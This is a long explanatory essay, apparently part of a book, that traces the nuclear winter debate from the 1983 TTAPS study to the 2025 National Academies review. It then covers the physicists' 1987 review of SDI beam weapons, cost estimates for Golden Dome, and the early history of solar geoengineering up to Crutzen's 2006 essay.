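In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and 230,000 of suburbs burn. Under the assumptions about fuel and smoke, the inner cities produce about 13 million tonnes of smoke and the suburbs 124 million. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, *Science*, 1983) reported that for many wars of several thousand megatons, light levels could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Its most surprising result was that an attack on 100 city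 centres, using less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic megatonnage, still brought on severe cold.

These numbers came from a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air with no oceans, coasts or winds. Sagan admitted this and estimated that a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He also listed effects that could make matters worse, such as smoke that lasts longer than the model assumed. The scientists had announced their findings at a Washington conference on 31 October and 1 November 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an unfriendly account in the libertarian magazine Reason, dwelt on the publicity.

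The Defense Department had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for its own assessment and paid for it through the Defense Nuclear Agency. The committee included Birks, two of the TTAPS scientists and two retired vice admirals. Its report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), assumed a war in which half the world's weapons, about 25,000, exploded with a total yield of 6,500 megatons. Of this, 1,500 megatons fell on targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. The report also assumed that three-quarters of the combustible material in the affected areas burned and that rain immediately removed half of the city smoke.

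The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across the northern temperate zone but would not endorse any specific number. Some reviewers had urged it to conclude that nobody could yet calculate the effects. It refused, partly because people might have taken a report without conclusions as a refutation. J. B. Knox, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in a 1984 memo to colleagues, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, that the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires, which might be larger than the uncertainty about what happened to the smoke afterwards. He was right that the smoke from fires would be the problem.

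SCOPE's team came next and tried to avoid both minimum and worst cases. It assumed a war of about 6,000 megatons that left 50 to 150 million tonnes of smoke in the atmosphere after rain removed 30 to 50 per cent on the first day. The team called the share removed by rain a major uncertainty in every assessment. If the war came between spring and early autumn, land under dense smoke could cool by 20 to 40°C within days, and average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could drop to those of autumn or early winter. A winter war would have much less effect, and in many places the result might be indistinguishable from an ordinary hard winter. The second volume, on farming and ecology, concluded that the indirect effects could do more harm worldwide than the explosions, in countries at peace as well as those at war.

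The best-known correction came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, who used a three-dimensional model with oceans, winds and rain. Their paper *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) reported a summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C over the northern continents, which they thought closer to a nuclear autumn than a nuclear winter. They considered human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold beyond which an attacker would automatically destroy itself. They still expected that famine could kill enormous numbers of people in countries outside the war.

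*The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), a Wall Street Journal article, went too far in declaring the theory dead. Thompson and Schneider's revision weakened the claim that everyone might die much more than the claim that billions might go hungry. Sagan's agricultural sources had estimated that cooling of 12 to 15°C would eliminate American wheat and corn, even if every tractor still worked. Thompson and Schneider's revised figure was close enough to that to ruin a harvest, and a shorter or milder cold spell in the growing season might do the same.

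### Sagan's argument against a first strike

In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan argued that launching a first strike would be national suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based missiles and the United States about 1,050. Destroying each silo reliably would take two or three warheads, and the attacker would also have to hit bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts, so a convincing first strike would need between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The attacker's own weapons would therefore exceed the threshold, and the smoke and dust would drift around the hemisphere and reach the attacker's country, perhaps after ten days.

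If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived an attack and was used to retaliate against cities, those 500 warheads alone might be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. Sagan concluded that both sides should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause one, keeping only a small percentage of their warheads.

Sagan also considered how a planner might try to avoid nuclear winter. An attack kept below the threshold for it would leave too many of the enemy's weapons intact. A treaty against targeting cities would be impossible to verify, because crews could change the coordinates in an hour. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would start few fires, and Sagan predicted that his findings would lead to calls for them. He thought this the most dangerous response, because such weapons would be ideal for a first strike that didn't trigger a nuclear winter.

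Shelters were also inadequate. The usual designs held food and water for a week or two, but families would have needed many months' supplies. A family that survived the first weeks in a hole covered with doors would have run out of food and come out to failed farms, disease and high levels of ultraviolet light.

Much of the first-strike argument depends on whether an attack on missile silos would start large fires. In a study paid for by the Pentagon, R. D. Small and B. W. Bush examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, with the local weather, vegetation and likely spread of fire at each. Their estimate of smoke production was lower than the comparable TTAPS figure by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. If they were right, an attacker who hit only remote silos in winter might produce very little smoke. The attack would still raise dust, and Weinberger put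 the uncertainty in the quantity of fine dust at about a factor of ten. Many military targets are also near cities, especially in Europe, and SCOPE's scientists pointed out that even a limited attack on military targets could cause large fires.

Deterrence also depends on what the adversary believes. Sagan conceded that a Doomsday Machine, a device that destroys everyone if war starts, is useless unless the adversary knows about it, but he thought publicity would solve this problem. Weinberger replied that nobody could be confident the Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter, or predict how believing in it would affect them in a crisis. American intelligence analysts did not know what the leaders privately thought, although their report *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) described Soviet research quite well, with help from a scientist who had defected.

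A deeper difficulty is that the argument also applies to the victim. If a first strike has already brought the climate close to catastrophe, retaliating would harm the victim further. A ruthless attacker might count on the victim to see this and hold back. Sagan answered that the attacker could never rely on such restraint, which seems right. But his argument then works best when both sides are sure of the science and equally afraid of what it predicts.

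Sagan's argument had some unexpected support from a National Research Council committee working under a Pentagon contract. The committee suggested that a nation starting a nuclear war might face major additional risks even if retaliation were somehow limited. This was far more cautious than "suicide", and the committee made no claim about a threshold. The evidence of the time probably could not support a stronger version of the argument.

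### The Pentagon's reading

In his March 1985 report, Weinberger accepted the basic mechanism of nuclear winter and said there was fairly general agreement that a major nuclear attack could trigger it. But the Pentagon rejected the claim that the effects could be quantified. The TTAPS model spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the start, so its temperatures fell much faster than they would in a three-dimensional model. It also assumed that smoke would leave a darkened atmosphere at the same rate as a normal one. A Pentagon advisory panel thought the evidence was as consistent with no long-term climatic effects as with months of freezing temperatures. Weinberger also dismissed the Soviet studies that Sagan had welcomed as independent confirmation, because the best-known one used an old American model and other people's smoke estimates.

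These were reasonable criticisms, and Weinberger called the simple model a valuable research tool. The policy section of his report is harder to defend. He argued that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing war, and that existing policy already prevented it. He called deterrence, new and more accurate weapons, arms reduction and missile defence all "fundamentally sound", and suggested that even a single layer of missile defence might protect the atmosphere better than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept.

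The report drew the opposite lesson for civil defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency thought it impractical to change its policies, including shelter plans, until the science was clearer, yet the report treated the same science as certain enough to support a new weapons programme. Weinberger did say that future measures might include earth-penetrating weapons, as Sagan had predicted.

The Palomar Corporation, a Pentagon consultant, wrote a 73-page study of the policy implications of nuclear winter for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The Pentagon released the study under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the consultants warned that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival". Evacuation protects people from blast and fire but does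 little for them if the farms around them fail.

Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* argued that the lesson people took from the research depended on what they already thought about nuclear war. People who believed such a war could be won, if there were any, had the most to learn from it.

### How far it changed policy

In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told an interviewer that nuclear winter models by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act". President Ronald Reagan had been less explicit in February 1985, when he told the New York Times that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could end with no victory for anyone. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, also records him calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

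Neither statement shows that the research caused a decision. Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before TTAPS, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The 1987 treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles followed a proposal his administration first made in 1981. Gorbachev spoke long after the events and had reasons to present his motives favorably. He may well have been sincere, and the research may have strengthened a view he already held, but that would not mean it changed Soviet policy.

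The documented American decisions on nuclear winter were modest. The Defense Department's research budget for it rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Department of Energy spent about $2 million a year. In private, officials took the problem seriously. According to the National Security Archive, a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 warned of "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 government study projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. Weinberger could point to falling numbers of American weapons and a nearly fourfold fall in their total yield, but those reductions had taken some 20 years and began long before concerns about soot.

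In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian of science Lawrence Badash described how the administration responded to the finding by claiming that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. Analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) found that US nuclear strategy has ignored nuclear winter because one country can do only so much alone to reduce the danger, and because the side that seems more worried about it may be at a disadvantage in a crisis. They argued for revisiting the strategy anyway, because deterrence might fail.

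The theory of nuclear winter seems to have changed how people talked about nuclear war more than how governments planned for it. It made it harder to argue in public that a nuclear war was survivable, but there is no good evidence that it led any government to remove a target from its war plans.

### The quarrel over soot

Research picked up again in the 2000s, when scientists used modern climate models to study smaller wars. In 2007, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere and found a global cooling of a little over 1°C that lasted for years. They assumed 150 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated that case in 2019 with a newer model and again found summer temperatures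 below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used models of crops, livestock and fisheries to estimate how soot from a nuclear war would affect the food supply. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve in countries that had not been bombed. These estimates assume that trade breaks down and adaptation is limited, so better planning could reduce the number of deaths.

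All the later steps depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the earlier estimate. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) took the same India–Pakistan war but simulated the fireball, the fire and its plume in detail. Their fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most of which never reached the stratosphere. None of their simulations that used the calculated plumes produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes directly in the upper atmosphere, as the earlier scientists had, they got similar cooling, so the dispute is mostly about how much soot the fires would send that high.

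Robock, Toon and their colleagues replied that the simulated city held too little fuel to feed a firestorm. That objection is reasonable, since a group at Livermore found in 2020 that soot climbed high over districts with a lot to burn and mostly stayed low over sparse ones. Asian city centres are dense, but they contain a lot of concrete, and nobody has measured their fuel well. Satellites tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 as it kept rising through the stratosphere, and Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* lists this among the reasons to take self-lofting seriously. The smoke shows that soot can climb by itself once it gets high enough, but not how much soot from a burning city would get that far.

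Congress ordered a new review in 2020, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought many earlier studies had used far too many high-yield weapons, and that combatants would be more likely to use about half of an arsenal than all of it. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate the effects of the four scenarios. Radioactive fallout was outside its brief. The committee judged uncertainty to be relatively large for fires and emissions and for human behaviour, and noted that it accumulates at every step in between.

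It mainly recommended comparison projects, in which different groups run the same cases on their own models. Climate scientists test their forecasts this way, and it would be the obvious way to settle the argument between Los Alamos and its critics. But the committee did not say which work should come first. It also asked for measurements of burning cities, which scientists had wanted in the 1980s and still lacked forty years later.

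Toon takes a firmer view. In the announcement of a lecture at Stanford in October 2026, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he estimated that explosions in populated areas would kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown would kill perhaps ten times as many. He listed several uncertainties: the likely targets, the fuel, the removal of smoke by rain and the response of farming.

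The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel in December 2024 to assess the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel has 21 experts, covers fallout as well as climate, farming, health and the economy, and will report to the Assembly in 2027. It first met in September 2025, took evidence from governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and had a session scheduled in Geneva for September 2026.

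The panel may find it hard to look impartial. After its first meeting, The Japan Times reported that the deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even Xia's team, whose estimates are among the highest, did not find that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

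## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the physicists' review

When Weinberger suggested in 1985 that missile defence might protect the atmosphere from nuclear winter, he was relying on a two-year-old programme that had not produced a weapon. President Reagan had announced it on television on 23 March 1983. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) conceded that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted something better. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that he called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He ordered a long-term research programme, with no design, price or completion date. The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the programme, which critics called Star Wars.

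### What an interception requires

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and its flight has four phases.

| Phase | Rough duration | What the defence has to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | One bright, hot rocket carrying all its warheads |
| Post-boost | A few minutes | A small vehicle releasing warheads and decoys |
| Midcourse | About 20 minutes | Warheads and decoys coasting through space |
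| Terminal | About a minute | Warheads falling through the air, which strips away light decoys |

The defence has to detect the launch, track the missile, tell warheads from decoys, aim, destroy the target and confirm that it was destroyed. Satellites easily see a rocket's exhaust, but the exhaust is far brighter than the missile, whose position inside the plume shifts with altitude and fuel. A beam weapon would have to aim with an error of less than one microradian, which is one metre at a distance of a thousand kilometres.

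Warheads are hardest to tell from decoys in midcourse, because a balloon with no air to slow it travels exactly like a warhead, and radar and infrared sensors mostly detect an object's surface. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, estimated that the Soviet Union could put half a million or more warheads and decoys into space. Even if the defence destroyed 80 per cent of the missiles during boost, 100,000 objects would be left. A shield over the whole country would therefore have depended heavily on the boost phase, when the defence would have only a few minutes to hit targets on the far side of the world.

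### Who the physicists were and what they could see

The American Physical Society, the main US professional body for physicists, authorised a study of beam weapons in November 1983 because scientists disagreed so widely about them. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, encouraged the idea. He thought an impartial study could bring scientific opinion together "in fulfillment of the President's aims".

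The co-chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who invented the carbon dioxide laser. Five of the 15 members came from the armed forces or from laboratories that worked on defence. The review committee included Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, who had worked out the principle of the laser together, and Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the society paid the rest. No federal money went into the study.

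The group had access to classified information, which made its conclusions harder to dismiss but also gave SDIO a say over what it could publish. In September 1986 the physicists submitted a draft of more than 800 pages that they believed contained nothing classified. In December SDIO told them that about half of it was. They went through the draft with officials paragraph by paragraph, replacing the passages at issue with their own calculations or with published references. The version that came back in March 1987 was missing so much that they refused to accept it, and further negotiation restored some of the text. The society released the report on 23 April.

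George Pake, who chaired the review committee, called the remaining cuts "small but significant". He wrote that the only serious loss was a detailed discussion of some countermeasures open to an attacker, and he assured readers that no secret information would overturn the basic conclusions.

### How large the gaps were

The physicists compared the best existing devices with what a defence would need.

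| Weapon | Best result by 1987 | Needed for missile defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | 100 times or more |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times or more |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules a pulse | 10,000 times or more |
| Free electron laser (light from a beam of electrons), at 1 micrometre | About 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
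| Neutral particle beam | Enough energy per particle, but too little current | More than 100 milliamps | About 100 times in current |

The X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, had worked in a test, but nobody had shown that it could be a useful weapon.

Power was only part of the problem, because a beam also spreads as it travels. Even a perfect beam makes a spot of roughly

spot width = 2.4 × λ × R / D

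where λ is the wavelength, R is the distance and D is the width of the mirror. A hydrogen fluoride laser has a wavelength of 2.8 micrometres. With an 8-metre mirror, about the largest that anyone could then build and turn quickly, its spot would be about 85 centimetres wide at 1,000 kilometres. If the beam spreads twice as much as the ideal, the same power covers four times the area. The fluoride laser's 200 kilowatts came with acceptable beam quality, but its design would be hard to enlarge, so a power gap of 100 probably understates the difficulty.

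Each battle station would need 100 to 700 kilowatts just to stay ready, which would require perhaps a hundred or more nuclear reactors in space. Ground-based lasers avoid that problem but cannot shoot through cloud. The study calculated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7 per cent chance of clear sky over at least one, and seven sites 99.97 per cent, which implies that each site would be clouded over about 31 per cent of the time.

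The physicists were most pessimistic about the survival of space-based equipment, which they called "highly questionable". Satellites follow known orbits, so an enemy can aim at them for much longer than the defence can aim at a rising missile. Mirrors and sensors are also more fragile than warheads. A laser too weak to stop a missile might still destroy the defence's satellites, so progress in beam weapons would also help the attacker.

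The physicists concluded that nobody yet knew enough to say whether the improvements were possible, and that finding out would take a decade or more of intensive research. They did not expect substantial deployment before 2000. Patel told reporters that the group had not said whether the system would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means", according to Physics Today. Their conclusion resembles the canal commission's "unproven", but they had stronger grounds for it because they had measured how much each device had to improve.

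The study did not cover costs, battle-management software or kinetic weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it.

### Nitze's test and Congress's reports

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set out the administration's own test for a missile defence in a speech in Philadelphia. He said the United States should deploy one only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that stopping one more missile had to cost less than building one more. Otherwise the Soviet Union could always get through by buying more missiles, and the shield would start an arms race that the defender would lose. The defence had to be able to survive an attack because an enemy would be tempted to strike a fragile one first in a crisis.

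The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, reached a similar conclusion in its 1985 report, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*: no defence could assure the survival of the American population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. A second report in 1988 took up the software, which the physicists had left out. Nobody could test the system under the conditions of a nuclear war, so the office saw a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first and only time anyone used it.

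### The defenders' replies

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* called the work "basically good physics" but argued that it could not determine whether the United States could deploy a defence in the 1990s. It said this would require examining near-term kinetic weapons, military tactics and the Soviet threat, and added that the neutral particle beam had performed much better than expected. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, published a more optimistic 70-page paper in May 1987. In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*, he challenged the report on ten technical points, and the co-chairs answered each one.

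Other defenders said that the programme could be worthwhile without a perfect shield. Reagan had asked for research, and the physicists had said that research must come first. A leaky defence could also strengthen deterrence, because a Soviet planner could not know which warheads would get through. This is a reasonable argument for protecting missile silos, where saving half of them would leave plenty for retaliation. The argument is much weaker for cities, since one warhead can destroy a city centre.

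The argument that SDI was useful as a bargaining chip is harder to judge. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep missile defence research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The programme clearly worried Soviet leaders, whatever the physicists thought of it. But a bargaining chip has to be something its owner is willing to trade, and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 missile treaty without getting any limit on SDI.

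### From beams to interceptors

SDIO had begun to change its priorities before the physicists finished their report, so the report could not have caused the change. Pake noted in April 1987 that the office now preferred kinetic weapons for the near term and wanted beams mainly to pick out decoys. When the report appeared, it dealt mostly with weapons that were no longer SDIO's first choice.

A kinetic interceptor destroys a missile by hitting it, so it needs no giant laser. One kilogram striking a missile at 10 kilometres a second carries 50 megajoules, about the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. But the interceptor has to reach the rocket before it burns out, so it must already be close by. By 1990 the leading design was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small satellites that would each find and ram a missile without waiting for orders from the ground.

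The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and that year President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping limited attacks of up to 200 warheads. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion without getting an operable system, according to the historians' notes accompanying Reagan (1983), *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, in a George Mason University collection. Later governments built a small defence using ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea.

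### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence of the whole country against any adversary, including Russia and China. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, called this a fundamental shift in American policy and asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget analysts, to estimate the cost. The project soon became known as Golden Dome. Trump had put its cost at $175 billion, according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), and said it would be finished before he left office.

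The interceptors in orbit are again the main problem. The Physical Society's 2025 report on missile defence concentrated on an attack from North Korea and still found most of the main technical problems unsolved. According to Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, the report estimated that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile, which burns out quickly, could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Wilkins multiplied this by the roughly 750 missiles that Russia and China may have and got 1.2 million interceptors. This multiplication is too simple, because missiles launched from places far apart would meet different satellites, but an attacker who wants to overwhelm the defence would launch them close together and all at once.

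CBO first estimated the cost of Golden Dome's space layer alone in 2025. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Defense News, 2025) explains that CBO started from two older studies, whose estimates ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000. Rockets had become much cheaper since then, and CBO's updated range was $160 billion to $542 billion, about a third less, according to Trimble's *CBO Estimates Half-Trillion Bill For Golden Dome Space Layer*. The system would still have only a limited capability.

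CBO's full estimate, *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, came out on 12 May 2026. It put the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars, with the space layer making up about 60 per cent. CBO did not know what the Pentagon planned to build, so it designed its own system from the executive order. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that CBO sized the system for a fairly large North Korean attack or "a modest attack from Russia or China". The space layer could stop up to ten missiles launched at nearly the same time.

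These figures are enough to apply Nitze's cost test. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the layer would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. To reach a missile during boost, the satellites must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres above the Earth, where the thin air drags them down within about five years.

1. Stopping ten missiles takes 7,800 satellites, or 780 for each missile. Nearly all of them are over some other part of the Earth at any given moment.
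2. If the enemy adds one missile to the salvo, the defence needs about 780 more satellites. At $22 million each, they cost $17 billion.
3. A fifth of them wear out every year, so replacements cost another $3.4 billion a year.
4. Suppose the enemy's extra missile costs $200 million, including its silo and warhead. The defender has then spent about 86 times as much as the attacker before replacing a single satellite.

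Each satellite would have to cost about $256,000 for the defender to break even on the first purchase. Mass production might cut the price a lot, but probably not by that much. Ground-based interceptors do better on this test because they do not spend most of their time over the wrong place, though they have to deal with decoys.

The space layer is also vulnerable to attack. If one interceptor is enough for each missile, CBO's design would have only about ten satellites within reach of a launch site at any moment. An attacker who destroyed them could launch missiles through the gap until other satellites moved into place.

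Other estimates vary with the size of the attack and how many missiles the buyer will allow to get through. According to Defense One (2026), Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calculated that enough interceptors to hit five missiles would cost about $1 trillion over two decades. Wilkins reports a much larger estimate from the institute of up to $6 trillion for 85,400 interceptors and a success rate close to 100 per cent. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, also found that they had to size and price the constellation separately for each adversary.

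The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, rejects CBO's figure and says that CBO assumed old technology and the wrong design. He puts the cost at $185 billion over the next decade. He is right that the two figures measure different things. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) notes that planned spending averages about $15 billion a year, which would come to $300 billion over 20 years, a quarter of CBO's total. Guetlein has also admitted that space-based interceptors may prove unaffordable. The rest of CBO's system would cost a little under $500 billion, but without the interceptors it could not hit missiles before they release their warheads and decoys.

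CBO asked the Golden Dome office for briefings but received none for months. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the first came five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026. At that hearing, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage seemed to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected and who would not. The physicists of 1987 had to fight to publish what they had seen, but CBO's analysts had seen almost nothing, so they can only estimate the cost of what the president ordered.

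Congress has kept funding Golden Dome, though on worse terms. The programme received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. The administration asked for another $17.5 billion for 2027, only about $400 million of it in the regular defence budget. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee moved part of the money into its regular bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for Golden Dome work that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation, a little over half of that request. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports the committee's view that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success.

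## Solar geoengineering and other emergency climate measures

Golden Dome's biggest weakness is its cost, but people who have estimated the cost of solar geoengineering mostly agree that reflecting enough sunlight to cool the planet would be cheap, and that one country could probably do it alone. They worry more about the side effects of the cooling and whether anyone could safely stop once they had started.

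### How particles would cool the planet

Clouds, ice, dust and air reflect about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sunlight arrives at about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe and over day and night, so the planet absorbs roughly 240. According to the Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air heats the planet by about 2.3 watts per square metre. Reflecting one per cent of the sunlight now absorbed would cancel out that heating, on average.

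The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it turns into fine sulphate droplets that scatter sunlight back to space. Volcanoes can cool the planet in the same way. According to the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015), Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by about 0.3°C for three years. Like soot after a nuclear war, sulphate lasts much longer in the stratosphere, where it stays for a year or two, compared with about a week lower down. A second method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine particles into low clouds over the sea to make them whiter, but scientists understand it much less well.

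Neither method removes carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish. Global rainfall would also be lower than if cuts in greenhouse gases had produced the same temperature. The pattern of cooling depends on where the particles go. Climate models show that injecting them in only one hemisphere could shift rainfall across the tropics.

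The cooling also lasts only as long as the flights continue. The Royal Society expects that if they stopped, the climate would return to roughly its unmasked state within one to two decades, a rebound called termination shock. If the particles were masking 1°C of warming, that degree would return at 0.5 to 1°C a decade, on top of any warming still under way. The planet has recently been warming by about a quarter of a degree a decade. Forests and reefs might not adapt quickly enough to the faster warming.

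Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the danger of sudden warming if aircraft stopped spraying reflective droplets is smaller than it sounds. The droplets take months to fall out of the stratosphere, and the flights are cheap enough for several countries to keep spare aircraft, so someone could resume before much warming occurred. That seems right for an accident or a terrorist attack, but the argument is less reassuring about a long war, an economic collapse, or governments that quarrel over whether to continue. No one could know at the outset how long the flights would have to last, possibly centuries.

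### The long reluctance

The idea of solar geoengineering is about as old as official concern about warming. *Climate Modification Schemes*, Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, describes a 1965 presidential panel that suggested spreading reflective material on the sea if carbon dioxide became a problem, but did not consider burning less fuel. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that a few aircraft flights a day, burning sulphur in the stratosphere, could counter global warming. He also warned that any such scheme would change the climate differently for different nations.

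American scientists mostly avoided geoengineering. When a National Academy of Sciences panel met in 1991 to list possible responses to warming, its members argued at length over whether to include it, since hope of a future fix might discourage people from cutting emissions. They reluctantly did. In 1997 Edward Teller, who had promoted both Plowshare and the Strategic Defense Initiative, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a sunscreen in the stratosphere would cost only a billion dollars a year. His support probably did little to win over climate scientists, who distrusted his record.

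The first climate model study of the scheme came from Teller's old laboratory, Livermore, in 2000. Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira dimmed the model's sun by 1.8 per cent to balance a doubling of carbon dioxide. The arithmetic is simple:

0.018 × 340 × 0.7 ≈ 4.3 watts per square metre

which is close to the 4 or so that doubled carbon dioxide adds. The two effects largely cancelled in the model, even though sunlight and greenhouse gases heat different places at different times. Few others followed. Ben Kravitz, a climate modeller at Indiana University, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that when he entered the field in 2007 he read every paper ever published on geoengineering, and it took him a couple of days.

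### The fight over Crutzen's essay

Paul Crutzen was the chemist whose work on smoke had started the nuclear winter debate, and he had since won a Nobel Prize for his research on ozone. Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, began with a dilemma about ordinary pollution. Sulphate from power stations and factories contributed to more than 500,000 deaths a year, but it also offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Cleaning the air would therefore save lives and heat the planet. He proposed putting sulphur into the stratosphere instead, where a few per cent of the amount would produce the same cooling. He also considered soot, which would need only 1.7 per cent of the mass and would create what he called minor "nuclear winter" conditions.

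Crutzen wrote that cutting emissions was by far the better solution, but that research on the alternative "should not be tabooed". When he sent the essay to the journal *Climatic Change*, some senior colleagues insisted that printing it would be irresponsible. The Independent (2006) reported that they feared it would encourage people to treat the symptoms of climate change and ignore the causes. The science journalist Eli Kintisch said in an Eco-Business interview, *Geoengineering*, that Crutzen's conclusion that the method needed study was hard to dispute, so his critics could do no more than oppose publication. After Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist and president of the National Academy of Sciences, intervened, the opponents accepted a compromise, and the journal printed the essay in August 2006 with six critical commentaries.

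Readers got the proposal and the objections on the same day, which was good and almost never happens with a drastic option. Some objections were already circulating. Gavin Schmidt (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, listed four tests for any such scheme. It must work, have minimal side effects, keep up with rising greenhouse gases and cost less than cutting emissions. He was most worried about the third, because the amount of sulphur would have to increase for as long as carbon dioxide did, and nobody could safely stop adding it.

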